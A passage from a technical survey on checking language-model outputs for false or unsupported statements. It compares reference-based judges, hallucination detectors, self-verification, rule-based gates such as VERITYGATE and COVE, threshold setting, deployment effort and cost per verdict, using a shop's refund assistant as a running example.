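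### When a reference helps and when it misleads

Many teams already have reference answers and could give the judge one of these instead of the source. Kumar and colleagues tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. They used FRANK, a collection of machine-written news summaries in which people have labelled each sentence as factual or not. The reference was the human-written summary that comes with each article.

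| What the judge saw besides the summary | Faulty sentences flagged | Sound sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| The reference | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| The article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| The article and the reference | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

Giving the judge only the reference was no better than giving it neither document, since the small difference between the first two rows is within the noise. More surprisingly, giving it the reference along with the article removed most of the article's benefit. The judge still found many of the faulty sentences, but it again flagged most of the sound ones.

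The likely reason is that two good summaries of one article can include different facts. The same thing could happen at the shop if the reference is "You can return the headphones, but you will get store credit", and the assistant writes "You can return them for store credit, and you have about two weeks left to do so." The policy supports the deadline, but the reference doesn't mention it, so a judge that relies on the reference may flag a correct and helpful sentence. Kumar and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that judges rely on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than searching a long article.

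Questions with a single correct answer gave the opposite result. On 500 pairs of correct and hallucinated answers from the HaluEval dataset, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.919 with the reference answer, 0.852 with the supporting text and 0.645 with neither. An answer to these questions is wrong if it disagrees with the reference, so the judge is right to treat a mismatch as an error.

The 0.919 is somewhat inflated because the correct answers in the test repeat the reference, which makes them very easy to accept as correct. The share of hallucinated answers flagged is a fairer comparison, and it was only slightly higher with the reference (88.2%) than with the supporting text (85.0%).

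The team's record of predictions helps show how far to trust these findings. Before running the experiments, they wrote 37 predictions containing 83 testable clauses, each with a pass mark. They never tested two of the clauses. Of the other 81, only 32 met their pass mark, although 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of the important failures were attempts to predict exact quantities from a 1950s theory of control systems. The measurements don't depend on that theory, but it is a poor guide to how large an effect to expect on a new task. Outsiders also can't confirm when the team wrote the predictions, because the record is in a private repository.

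Both predictions about references on FRANK held, but when the team wrote the first, it had already seen the results with the article alone and with neither article nor reference. The HaluEval result came from an exploratory run with no prediction. Each finding rests on one dataset and one judge, and each was nearly the same across three runs. The FRANK figures also depend on a small language model that matched the errors the judge reported to the labelled errors, and no person checked the matches. The benefit of providing the source is the most secure of these findings because the LLM-AggreFact figures need no such matching.

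### References that conflict with what the judge has learned

Even when there is only one correct answer, a judge may not follow the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and told 13 judges to mark answers against the reference provided. For each question, they wrote one answer that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement. A judge that follows its instructions should pass the answer that matches the reference it was given, and random guessing would be right half the time.

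Some replacements were random names or terms of the same type, and others were plausible mistakes. The table gives accuracy on science questions, which produced the largest drops:

| Judge | Original reference | Random replacement | Original reference | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
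| Qwen-3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

The judges often rejected an answer that plainly matched the reference they were given. Lee and colleagues traced this to what the models had learned in training. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement reference was the judge's own wrong answer to the question, so the judges were able to do the task. The drops were also larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, which are less firmly encoded in models.

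A reference may conflict with a judge's training because it is false, in which case the judge is arguably right to distrust it. But it may also conflict because it is newer than the training data or describes a local exception. For example, a judge trained on thousands of ordinary refund policies might resist a reference that says a particular shop gives no refunds on sale items.

Changing the prompt helped only partly. With random replacements on the science questions, a firmer instruction reduced GPT-4o's drop from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2. The choice of model mattered much more. Larger models within a family were no less affected, but GPT-5 barely changed, and the reasoning version of Qwen was far steadier than the ordinary one. Developers who use a small, cheap judge can run the same test by altering a few dozen references and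 counting how often the verdicts follow the altered versions.

Judges can also follow a wrong reference. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied judges that check tool calls, the requests an AI agent sends to other software, such as a request for details of a rental car with a particular ID. They gave four judges a reference that stated the correct value, then replaced that value with a wrong one. On two of the three benchmarks, the judges' acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 points, and their acceptance of wrong values rose by 20 to 58 points.

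The two studies are compatible. A judge has learned a lot about science but nothing about the ID of a rental car, so in the second case it has no prior knowledge that conflicts with the reference. A shop's own policy is probably more like the car ID, so an outdated reference could lead the judge to pass false promises and reject correct replies.

### References that leave out correct answers

A reference can also be correct but incomplete. Suppose a quiz asks for an actor who has played the Joker and the reference lists only Heath Ledger. A judge that relies on the reference may reject "Jack Nicholson", another correct answer.

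Judges commonly reject correct answers because the references are incomplete. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) examined 624 answers to open-ended factual questions. A judge that saw only the references wrongly rejected 66 answers and wrongly accepted 5, and most of the wrong rejections happened because the references were incomplete. Exact match does even worse, partly because it rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the reference.

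The older results from Badshah and Sajjad fit this pattern. They had three judges vote on answers while seeing the reference, then compared the outcome with the majority verdict of human markers, for three generators on three datasets. The judges passed fewer answers than the humans in eight of the nine comparisons and the same number in the ninth. The gap was usually between 1 and 4 points, but it reached 7 on questions about popular misconceptions.

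A match with the reference is therefore much stronger evidence that an answer is correct than a mismatch is that it's wrong. In a later sample of 998 answers, Feng and colleagues estimated that about 30% of the answers that reference-based labels marked wrong were correct, while only about 4% of those marked correct were wrong. Because of this difference, their scheme accepts an answer that matches a reference unless the answer also contains a serious factual error. Otherwise it uses evidence from Wikipedia, retrieved using the question alone so that the answer can't influence the search.

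They compared this with a judge given only the references, and answers were scored from 0 to 1. With the new scheme, the average shortfall from a perfect score on correct answers fell from 0.198 to 0.082, but the average score on wrong answers rose from 0.027 to 0.073. The new scheme is better overall and suits a team that wants a fair measure of how often its generator is right. It is less suitable when accepting a wrong answer would do serious harm.

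### The case for references on open-ended tasks

Shi and colleagues found that references can help judges on open-ended tasks, although the FRANK results suggest withholding them. They tested 11 open models as judges on five datasets, which included general instructions, conversation and summarisation. Each judge chose the better of two outputs, and accuracy was the share of choices that agreed with human annotators.

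| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Basic comparison, no reference | 72.3% |
| Detailed comparison, no reference | 73.7% |
| Reference written by the judge, with little guidance on using it | 73.3% |
| Reference written by GPT-4o, with little guidance on using it | 74.0% |
| Reference written by GPT-4o, with detailed guidance (RefEval) | 79.1% |

Most of the improvement came from the instructions on how to use the reference. The RefEval prompt includes instructions to check facts against the reference, work out why the reference is a good response, and assess how closely each output matches it. On the summarisation dataset, accuracy rose from 71.0% with the detailed prompt and no reference to 74.5% with RefEval.

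Weaker judges gained the most from references. Llama-3-8B rose from 72.3% to 77.5%, while Llama-3.1-70B rose only from 85.6% to 85.9% and one 14-billion-parameter model got slightly worse. A developer with a strong judge can expect little benefit from a reference written by another model, although Shi and colleagues found that references edited by people improved frontier judges.

A reference may have helped with these summaries and not with the ones in FRANK partly because the judges had different tasks. In RefEval, the judge decides which of two outputs is better overall, and a good example helps with that. The FRANK judge had to find false statements, which requires the facts in the article. In a comparison, a reference that omits a fact may also penalize both outputs about equally, so the better one can still win. This can't be the whole explanation, because Shi and colleagues also report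 gains when judges score a single output. Kumar and colleagues also used a different prompt, and clearer guidance might have limited the harm from the reference.

RefEval's guidance would not suit the refund assistant in any case, because it has the judge discourage content that goes beyond the reference. The judge would mark the reply down for its correct sentence about the return deadline. That may be acceptable for ranking models, but a correct extra sentence is a bad reason to withhold an answer.

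Subramanian's results also depend on the kind of task. All 14 models he tested did better with a reference on JudgeBench, where the judge picks the correct response from two. On RewardBench 2, which is more varied and has the judge pick the best of four responses, 11 of the 14 did worse with a reference than with a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Under the reference prompt, the judge had to check whether a response's final answer agreed with the reference, which is hard when the response has no final answer.

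Legal questions are a middle case because the replies are long, but statutes and precedents limit what a correct reply can conclude. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) reports that references significantly improve the judging of legal answers and attributes the improvement to these limits. Refund questions are similar. The shop could check the outcome (store credit) against a reference and every other statement in the reply against the policy.

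### Letting the judge write its own reference

A developer without references can ask the judge to answer the question first and then compare the output with its own answer. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, tested this with 11 models. On MMLU Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, it worked better than ordinary step-by-step judging once a model could answer more than half of the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues expect the threshold to differ on other tasks. The danger is that a judge that gets the question wrong will tend to reject correct answers.

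A judge may also mark against its own answer without being asked to. In one HaluEval test without the supporting text, Kumar and colleagues' judge flagged 20% of correct answers when it was given only the answer, but 54% when it was also given the question. They suspect that the question led the judge to form its own answer, but the two prompts were also worded differently, so this is only a possible explanation.

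A reference adds little if the judge writes it from the same limited information it already has. Ma and colleagues measured this on multi-step tasks such as travel bookings, where the judge, Qwen3.8-27B, saw only a shortened history of the agent's work. Its AUROC was 0.789 without a reference and 0.818 when it wrote its own from the shortened history. AUROC rose to 0.951 when a separate run of the same model wrote the reference from the full history.

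That separate run did not see the proposed value it would help to check. When the writer could see that value, it was up to six times as likely to name a wrong value as the expected one.

The shop could copy this method by giving a model the policy and the customer's message, without the assistant's reply, and asking which of the three refund codes applies. A second step would compare that code with the reply. This check is only as reliable as the model's reading of the policy, and a model that shares the generator's weaknesses may misread the policy in the same way.

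### A rule for each situation

1. If there is one correct answer and the developer has it, compare the output with it, using exact match for fixed formats and a judge for free text. Accept a match. Treat a mismatch as a reason to check the source, search for evidence or ask a person, unless the list of correct answers is known to be complete.
2. If the source is available and the aim is to find false or unsupported statements, give the verifier the source. Leave out any reference that is only one of many acceptable answers. If part of the output has a single correct value, check that part separately against a reference.
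3. If there is one acceptable answer out of many and no source, use the reference to rank outputs and not to block them. Tell the judge exactly how to use it, and compare a sample of its verdicts with human ones first.
4. If there is neither, try to retrieve a source. If that fails, use a stability-based scheme, or let the judge answer first if tests show that it usually gets such questions right. Use the verdict to decide what a person should check, because the judges in Kumar and colleagues' tests did little better than chance on LLM-AggreFact without the source.

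## Zero-shot use and ease of deployment

The shop can give a verifier its refund policy, but it has no labelled replies with which to train or tune one. It therefore needs a zero-shot scheme. Papers use this term loosely, because a scheme can need data in four separate ways:

1. Training on other data. Someone else trained the verifier on examples from other tasks, and the developer downloads the result. Entailment models work this way.
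2. Training on the user's task. The developer collects outputs from their own system, labels them as sound or defective, and trains the verifier on them.
3. Examples in the prompt. The developer writes a few worked examples, which go into every request and leave the model itself unchanged.
4. Labels for the threshold. The scheme returns a score, and the developer needs labelled outputs to decide which scores should pass.

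A strictly zero-shot scheme may be trained on other data, but it needs no training on the task, no examples and no labels to set a threshold. Many schemes called zero-shot do need labels for the threshold. For example, the zero-shot version of SummaC needed labelled summaries to set its thresholds.

| Scheme | Training on other data | Training on the task | Examples in the prompt | Labels for a threshold |
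|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | No | No | No | No |
| SummaC, zero-shot version | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| MiniCheck | Yes | No | No | Has a default of 0.5, which labels can test |
| SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Judge that answers yes or no | Yes, as a general-purpose model | No | Optional | No |
| SAPLMA (hidden-state probe) | No | Yes | No | Yes |

A judge that answers yes or no has no numerical threshold, but the wording of its prompt can make it too strict or too lenient. The shop would still need some labelled replies to check for this.

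### Setting a threshold

Suppose the shop runs a stability-based scheme on 200 replies and asks its staff to mark each one. They find 20 defective replies, and the risk scores look like this:

| Risk score | Sound replies | Defective replies | All replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 to 0.2 | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 45 | 3 | 48 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 27 | 6 | 33 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

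Without the staff's marks, the shop would see only the last column. Those counts fall steadily from 100 to 4, with no gap to suggest where the sound replies end and the defective ones begin. With the marks, the shop can work out what each threshold would do:

| Flag scores above | Defective replies flagged | Sound replies flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 19 of 20 | 81 of 180 | 0.75 |
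| 0.4 | 16 of 20 | 36 of 180 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 10 of 20 | 9 of 180 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 4 of 20 | 0 of 180 | 0.60 |

The scheme produced its scores without labels, but a user would need labels to discover that a threshold of 0.6 would miss half of the defective replies.

A limit on reviews can partly replace the labels. If the staff can review 200 of every 1,000 replies, the shop can send them the riskiest fifth. The shop would then know its workload but not how many false promises still reach customers.

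Even 200 labels give only a rough estimate of the share of defects caught, because defects are rare and most of the labels go to sound replies. If 20 of the 200 replies are defective and 16 of those are flagged, the rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. The threshold may also stop working if the shop changes its generator, because one that varies its wording more could raise the scores of all its replies, including sound ones.

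### How much accuracy labels add

OpenHalDet, the June 2026 benchmark by Li and colleagues, gives an idea of what a developer loses by having no labels. It runs 16 detectors on 17 datasets covering tasks such as question answering, summarization, mathematics, coding and tool calling. All the detectors score the same replies from each of four generators. Three detectors use only text, five use token probabilities and eight use hidden states.

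The table shows each group's average AUROC, followed by the best single detector that used no labels and the best one that did.

| Generator | Text only | Token probabilities | Hidden states | Best without labels | Best with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.661 | 0.665 | 0.659 | 0.693 (SelfCheckGPT with BERTScore) | 0.755 (MIND) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.676 | 0.678 | 0.691 | 0.732 (perplexity) | 0.784 (SAPLMA) |
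| Qwen3-8B | 0.606 | 0.646 | 0.650 | 0.718 (self-evaluation) | 0.757 (SAPLMA) |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.618 | 0.652 | 0.658 | 0.706 (self-evaluation) | 0.757 (MIND) |

Detectors that read hidden states have the highest group average on three generators, but never by more than 0.013, and the lowest on Llama-3.2-3B. The choice of detector within a group matters much more than the choice of group. On Llama-3.2-3B, for example, two hidden-state methods, MIND and CCS, average 0.755 and 0.567. MIND is a small network that reads the hidden states from the end of the reply and their average over the whole reply. CCS looks for a pattern in the hidden states that separates a statement from its opposite. Among the text-only methods, asking the generator to state its confidence as a number scores 0.580, while SelfCheckGPT with BERTScore scores 0.693.

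Of the eight hidden-state methods, only EigenScore, which measures how much the hidden states vary across several samples, uses no labels. Li and colleagues list MIND and CCS as unsupervised, but the benchmark's version of MIND trains on replies labelled correct or hallucinated, and its version of CCS uses labels to decide which end of the scale means "hallucinated".

For each generator, the best detector trained on labels beats the best one without them by 0.04 to 0.06. This is a useful gain, but a developer would have to label outputs from their own task to get it, because the trained detectors were trained on 60% of each dataset and tested on another 20%. The best detector without labels also varies with the generator, so a developer would need some labels even to choose one.

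Averages over 17 datasets can also hide a poor result on the task that matters. RAGTruth, where the generator answers from supplied material, is the closest dataset to the refund assistant. With Llama-3.2-3B as the generator, SelfCheckGPT with BERTScore drops to 0.543 on RAGTruth, close to chance. Perplexity, which is based on the average −log p of the reply's tokens, scores 0.621, and SAPLMA scores 0.703.

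The benchmark's labeling method and the small size of some test sets make these figures less certain. GPT-4o-mini assigned the labels, even for code, by comparing each reply with reference answers, which may be incomplete. The test set for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, has only 33 replies, and SelfCheckGPT's entailment variant scores 0.526 on it, with a confidence interval from 0.309 to 0.761.

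Li and colleagues also use the test labels to choose the direction of each detector's score. They therefore score a detector that ranks replies backwards as if it ranked them correctly, which is why none of their published AUROCs is below 0.5. A developer without labels cannot tell whether a score runs backwards.

### Reusing a probe on another task

A developer could avoid labelling data if a probe trained by someone else worked on their task, as a downloaded entailment model often does. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested this in *PARALLAX* with their own probe, DRIFT, which reads how the hidden states change between layers. Using Llama-3.3-70B, they trained DRIFT on each of six datasets in turn and tested each trained probe on all six.

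The probe transferred poorly between datasets. When trained on HaluBench, a collection of questions from several fields, it reached an AUROC of 0.804 on HaluBench but only 0.481 to 0.595 on the other five datasets. Of the 30 transfers from one dataset to another, 24 gave an AUROC below 0.55, and the best reached 0.725. This is partly because the probe was weak on most of the datasets even when trained on them. Still, the HaluBench result suggests that a probe can learn one dataset well and perform close to chance on others.

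The study also shows how much MIND depends on labels. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained MIND without labels, as its inventors intended, by treating uncertain answers as hallucinations. It scored between 0.48 and 0.67 on the six datasets, compared with averages of 0.74 to 0.76 in OpenHalDet, where it had real labels. The datasets and generators differ, so labels may not explain the whole gap.

Real labels don't guarantee success either. SAPLMA scored 0.91 on HaluBench, but a control that compares only the wording of answers scored 0.77, so wording may account for part of that result. On RAGTruth, SAPLMA scored 0.46 in *PARALLAX* and 0.70 to 0.78 in OpenHalDet. The two studies used different generators and different labels (from human experts in *PARALLAX* and GPT-4o-mini in OpenHalDet), and neither tested which difference matters. A developer can take published scores as a reason to test a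 probe on their own outputs, but shouldn't rely on them to predict the result.

### Asking the generator to check itself

Self-verification needs no second model, no training and no examples. The generator answers a question, then receives its answer in a new prompt and judges whether it is correct. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) tested whether this extra step is better than a confidence score that the generator's first pass already provides.

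The test used multiple-choice questions and five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. For the self-check, the model was given the question and its chosen answer, and the score was the probability of "True" as the next token, relative to "False". The competing likelihood score added up the log probabilities of each option's tokens, then converted the totals into shares that sum to 1. If two options have totals of −2 and −4, the better one gets a confidence of e⁻²/(e⁻² + e⁻⁴), or 0.88.

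The table shows the AUROC of both scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, and on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

| Model | ARC: self-check | ARC: summed likelihood | TruthfulQA: self-check | TruthfulQA: summed likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| Phi-2 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
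| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

The self-check helped three of the five models on ARC-Challenge and none of them on TruthfulQA. A plausible explanation is that models repeat the misconceptions they have learned when they check their answers. Phalod offers a similar interpretation but didn't test it, and the two datasets differ in other ways too. TinyLlama scored 0.363 because it gave its wrong answers more confidence than its right ones. Using test labels to choose the score's direction would make the same result look like a respectable 0.637.

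OpenHalDet includes a similar self-check and shows the same reversal for Qwen3-8B. The self-check scored higher than perplexity on ARC-Challenge (0.764 to 0.707) and lower on TruthfulQA (0.604 to 0.632), though the TruthfulQA gap is small for a test set of about 150 replies. For Llama-3.1-8B, the self-check scored lower than perplexity on both. How well a self-check works therefore seems to depend on the model as well as the questions.

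A higher AUROC didn't always mean fewer errors in use. If a system built on Qwen-7B answers only the half of the ARC questions it is most confident about, 12.1% of its answers are wrong with the self-check and 14.8% with the summed likelihood. If it answers 80% of the questions, 27.1% are wrong with the self-check and 23.5% with the summed likelihood. The two scores aren't always applied to the same answers, because the self-check is applied to the option with the highest average likelihood per token, and the summed likelihood to the option with the highest sum. Summing probably picked the correct option more often.

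Rewording the self-check prompt raised Qwen-1.5B from 0.548 to 0.620 on TruthfulQA, so a new prompt may need a new threshold. In some cases the self-check ranked answers better while its probabilities became less accurate, so a score of 0.8 can't be read as an 80% chance that the answer is right.

These models are small by current standards, and multiple-choice questions are easier to check than free text. The refund assistant also couldn't use this exact method, because its generator's interface doesn't return probabilities. The shop could ask for a plain yes or no, or for a stated confidence, but in OpenHalDet stated confidence was the weakest text-only method for two of the four generators and the second weakest for the other two.

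### Worked examples in place of training

Some teams have a handful of worked examples but not the hundreds of labels that training requires. ReFeri, which Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples*, introduced, uses such examples twice. They first go into the prompt, where they help the generator write several candidate answers. ReFeri then uses them to choose among the candidates, in three steps:

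1. Compute the forward score, which is the average log probability of the candidate's tokens when the prompt contains the examples. A high score means that the candidate fits the pattern of the examples.
2. Find the example whose question is most similar to the new one. Put the candidate into the prompt in its place, next to the remaining examples, and measure how much this prompt raises the log probability of that example's correct answer compared with a prompt that has no examples. This is the backward score.
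3. Subtract the backward score from the forward score and choose the candidate with the highest result.

The subtraction penalises candidates that copy superficial features of the examples. For instance, a candidate with a forward score of −0.35 and a backward score of 0.20 gets −0.55, so it ranks below one with scores of −0.40 and 0.05, which gets −0.45.

ReFeri requires a model that returns token probabilities, but this can be a small model separate from the generator. With GPT-4o as the generator and an 8-billion-parameter model as the scorer, average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 71.5%, compared with 68.4% for picking one of five candidates at random. A 1-billion-parameter scorer reached 71.3%. Across three generators, ReFeri's relative gain was 8.2% over random choice and 2.6% over the strongest alternative method.

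However, ReFeri always chooses one of the candidate answers, even if all five contain a false promise of a full refund. It can improve the answers a system sends, but a shop that wants to stop false promises still needs a verifier that passes or fails each answer.

### A deployment checklist

Papers often describe a scheme as simple to deploy without saying what they count. Developers can make the claim testable with seven questions, each of which has a number or a short fact as its answer:

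1. How many models or services does the team have to host for the scheme?
2. What must the generator provide: text, token probabilities or hidden states?
3. How many processing steps come between the raw reply and the check?
4. How many prompts, thresholds, rules and other settings does someone have to maintain?
5. How many verdicts change when the team runs the verifier twice on the same 100 replies?
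6. How many additional outside companies receive customer data?
7. How many models run by outside suppliers can change the verdict on a reply that has stayed the same?

The answers depend on the setup, so the table covers five specific designs for the refund assistant. The rule checker compares a refund code with the order record. The entailment model runs on the shop's server, and the rented generator first rewrites each sentence so that it makes sense on its own. The stability-based scheme is SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model. The judge is a rented model that answers yes or no. For the hidden-state probe, the shop would have to replace its rented generator with an open model on its own server.

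| | Rule checker | Entailment model | Stability-based scheme | Judge | Hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models to host | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Access to generator | Text | Text | Text | Text | Hidden states |
| Processing steps | 1 (normalise the code) | 2 (split, rewrite) | 1 (split) | 0 | 1 (extract activations) |
| Things to maintain | One rule per policy condition | 1 prompt, 1 threshold | 1 threshold, 2 sampling settings | 1 prompt | 1 threshold, choice of layer, training data |
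| Same verdict when repeated | Yes | Not always, because the rewriting can vary | Not always, because the samples vary | Not always | Yes, on the same setup |
| New companies receiving data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1, unless the generator's supplier also provides the judge | 0 |
| Outside models that can change a verdict | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Adding these answers up would be a mistake, because a single one can rule out a scheme. The probe needs hidden states, which the shop's current generator doesn't provide, and labelled replies, which the shop doesn't have. The same probe might be one of the easier options for a company that already hosts an open model and has a large set of labelled outputs.

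The counts can also show work that a description of the scheme leaves out. Even if the shop runs the entailment model on its own server, the rewriting step adds a prompt, a source of variation and a dependence on a rented model. If the shop drops that step, it avoids all three but may miss the error in "You will get a full refund".

Setting a judge's randomness to its minimum usually makes its verdicts more consistent, but a hosted service may still give different answers to the same request. Repeating 100 checks costs little and shows how often this happens. A team that has to explain old verdicts should store each one with the exact prompt and model version, because rerunning the check may give a different verdict.

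Suppliers also update and retire their models. Where they offer dated versions, the shop can keep using one until it is retired, and test the replacement before switching. To do this, the shop can run the old and new judges on the 200 labelled replies from the threshold example and inspect every verdict that changes. If the generator changes, every scheme needs to be tested again on fresh replies, because the new model may make different mistakes. A probe also needs to be retrained, because it was trained on the old model's hidden states.

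### What VERITYGATE can and can't check

Rule checkers do best on most of these questions, which makes it attractive to extend them from short codes to longer text. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) does this for explanations of credit card recommendations. An optimisation program chooses the cards and records the evidence for its choice. A language model then writes the explanation as a list of claims. For each claim, it must declare the type and the evidence, names and numbers that the claim relies on.

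Ordinary code then puts each claim through four checks, which Gupta calls gates:

1. The evidence that the claim cites exists in the record.
2. Every declared name is on the list of allowed names.
3. Every declared number exactly matches an allowed number.
4. The cited evidence is of the right type. For example, a claim that one card beats another must cite a comparison.

The user sees only the claims that pass all four gates. The code always returns the same verdict for the same claim and record, needs no training or threshold, and runs in a tiny fraction of a second.

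The gates rejected 80.3% of GPT-4o-mini's claims and 47.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Gupta warns that these figures are not hallucination rates. After the models had one chance to repair their claims, all 841 of Sonnet's rejected claims still failed the fourth gate, and only one also had a disallowed number. The original prompt didn't list which evidence each type of claim must cite, so many of these claims may have been true statements with the wrong citation. The rejections still affect users, because 24.7% of GPT-4o-mini's explanations had no claims left to show after repair.

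The main weakness is that the gates check only what the language model declares. In one case the text mentioned "general purchases", which was not on the list, but the claim passed because the model had declared no names. The number gate is too literal, and rejects 2400.0 when the record contains 2400.00. Gupta asked three people whether 25 claims used only names and numbers from the evidence. The program gives the same verdict each time it checks a claim, but its verdicts matched the majority view on half of the 24 claims that could be compared, which is about what chance would produce.

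The gates also don't check whether a number belongs to the name beside it. A claim that gives one card the annual fee of another could pass, because both the name and the fee are on the lists. Similarly, the refund policy contains both "full refund" and "store credit", so a list of allowed outcomes taken from it would accept either one. The shop would need a program that reads the order record and allows only the outcome that applies to this customer. That program would be specific to one business, as are the evidence types and rules in VERITYGATE, and Gupta tested the design only on credit cards.

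### What COVE can and can't check

*COVE* (Shrivastava and Dharmala, 2026) requires less of the surrounding system. It is a layer of Python code around a single call to a language model. Before the call, it improves the prompt, for instance by adding a missing output format. After the call, it compares the structure of the output with earlier valid outputs and checks whether several quality scores agree. An output passes if its main scores average at least 0.6 and a confidence value based on that agreement is at least 0.5.

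The structural comparison shows what this kind of check can miss. Its score is

score = 0.4 × structure + 0.3 × field names + 0.3 × value types

and anything above 0.3 counts as a match. Suppose a valid output from the refund assistant has three fields: outcome, item and days left. A new output with the same fields scores 1.0 even if its outcome is "refund" when it should be "credit". An output with one field missing gets 0 for structure. If two-thirds of the names and types still match, it scores 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 and also passes this check. COVE has a separate check for expected fields that might catch the missing one, but a wrong value of the right type would still look normal.

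Shrivastava and Dharmala report that COVE raised accuracy on 11 text datasets from 45.2% to 82.1%. Much of this gain comes from better prompts, since accuracy fell by 15.3 points when they removed the prompt corrections. The 82.1% figure measures the accuracy of the final outputs, so it doesn't show how often the checks pass a wrong answer. It also comes from one run with one model. They haven't yet compared COVE with a judge or a stability-based scheme on the same data. Factual accuracy is one of the main scores for question answering, but they don't explain how the code can measure it for a new question without a reference.

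COVE does well on the deployment checklist because it needs no additional model to host and sends data to no new company. But its verdicts are less repeatable than the word "deterministic" suggests. The code stores past errors and output patterns in files that it updates as it runs, and its confidence formula changes once it has ten earlier results. So the same output could pass one week and fail the next, unless the team keeps a copy of the files for each version.

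COVE isn't fully zero-shot either, because its memory needs representative examples before it can help with a new task. It comes with preset thresholds of 0.6 and 0.5, but there is no evidence that they suit tasks other than the ones it was tested on. Shrivastava and Dharmala say it offers little for creative writing or subjective summaries, where structure indicates almost nothing about quality. For the refund assistant, COVE could check that the reply has a valid refund code in the right field, but the shop would need another way to compare the code and the text with the policy.

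## Runtime and cost per verdict

The shop needs a verdict within three seconds and would like each one to be cheap. These are separate requirements, because "fast" or "efficient" can refer to any of four quantities:

- Latency is the time that the verifier adds to one customer's wait.
- Total computation is the work that all the machines do for one verdict.
- Throughput is the number of verdicts that a given set of machines can return per second.
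- Price is what the developer pays per verdict, including for machines that sit idle.

Suppose the generator takes two seconds to write an answer, and a stability-based scheme needs nine more answers. Writing them one after another adds 18 seconds. If the generator writes all ten at the same time, the extra answers add almost no latency, but generation still takes ten times as much computation. A judge takes much less computation but can't start until the reply is complete. If it needs one second, the total wait is three seconds. The scheme that uses more computation can therefore have lower latency.

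### A cost formula

The price of a verdict has three parts:

cost per verdict = E + S + F/N

E is the cost of obtaining evidence, such as further answers or retrieved documents. S is the cost of scoring the reply against that evidence. F is the fixed monthly cost of hosting the verifier, and N is the number of verdicts per month.

E is zero when the system already has the evidence. The shop retrieves the policy passage to write the reply, so the verifier can use it without retrieving it again.

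The fixed cost per verdict, F/N, depends on traffic. Suppose the shop sends 3,000 replies a day, or 90,000 a month, and a server for a small entailment model costs $600 a month. Hosting alone then costs 0.67 cents per verdict. A rented judge that costs 0.5 cents per verdict, with no hosting cost, is cheaper at $450 a month. The server only becomes cheaper above 120,000 replies a month, even if scoring on it costs nothing extra.

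### CheckEmbed's complexity analysis

Besta and colleagues compare the running time and computation of several schemes using two measures from the theory of parallel algorithms, depth and work. Depth is the running time with unlimited parallel hardware, so it corresponds to latency. Work is the total number of operations. Their formulas use k for the number of sampled answers, s for the number of sentences in an answer and d for the number of values in an embedding. W_I is the work of running a language model once, and W_M is the work of computing one embedding.

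The work for CheckEmbed is

k(W_M + W_I) + O(k²d)

The first term covers writing and embedding k answers. The second covers comparing every pair of embeddings, which takes work that grows in proportion to k²d. Ten answers give 45 pairs, and with embeddings of 4,096 values, the size that five of the six tested models use, the dot products take about 184,000 multiplications. In practice, this is tiny compared with the roughly 14 billion operations that an embedding model with 7 billion parameters needs to read a single token.

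For SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model, the formula is ksW_I + O(ks), because the entailment model compares each of the s sentences with each of the k samples. The two formulas aren't directly comparable. W_I means writing a whole answer in the first and running a small entailment model once in the second, which may be hundreds of times cheaper. The second formula also leaves out the cost of writing the samples, although SelfCheckGPT needs them as much as CheckEmbed does. Separate symbols make the comparison fairer, with W_G for writing an answer and W_N for an entailment call:

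- CheckEmbed: kW_G + kW_M + O(k²d)
- SelfCheckGPT: kW_G + ksW_N + O(ks)

Both schemes pay kW_G, which is usually by far the largest term.

### What the 30- to 300-fold speed-up measures

Besta and colleagues report that CheckEmbed runs 30 to 300 times faster than BERTScore and SelfCheckGPT. They timed embedding 20 answers and comparing all pairs, but not generating the answers, so the speed-up applies to S but not to E.

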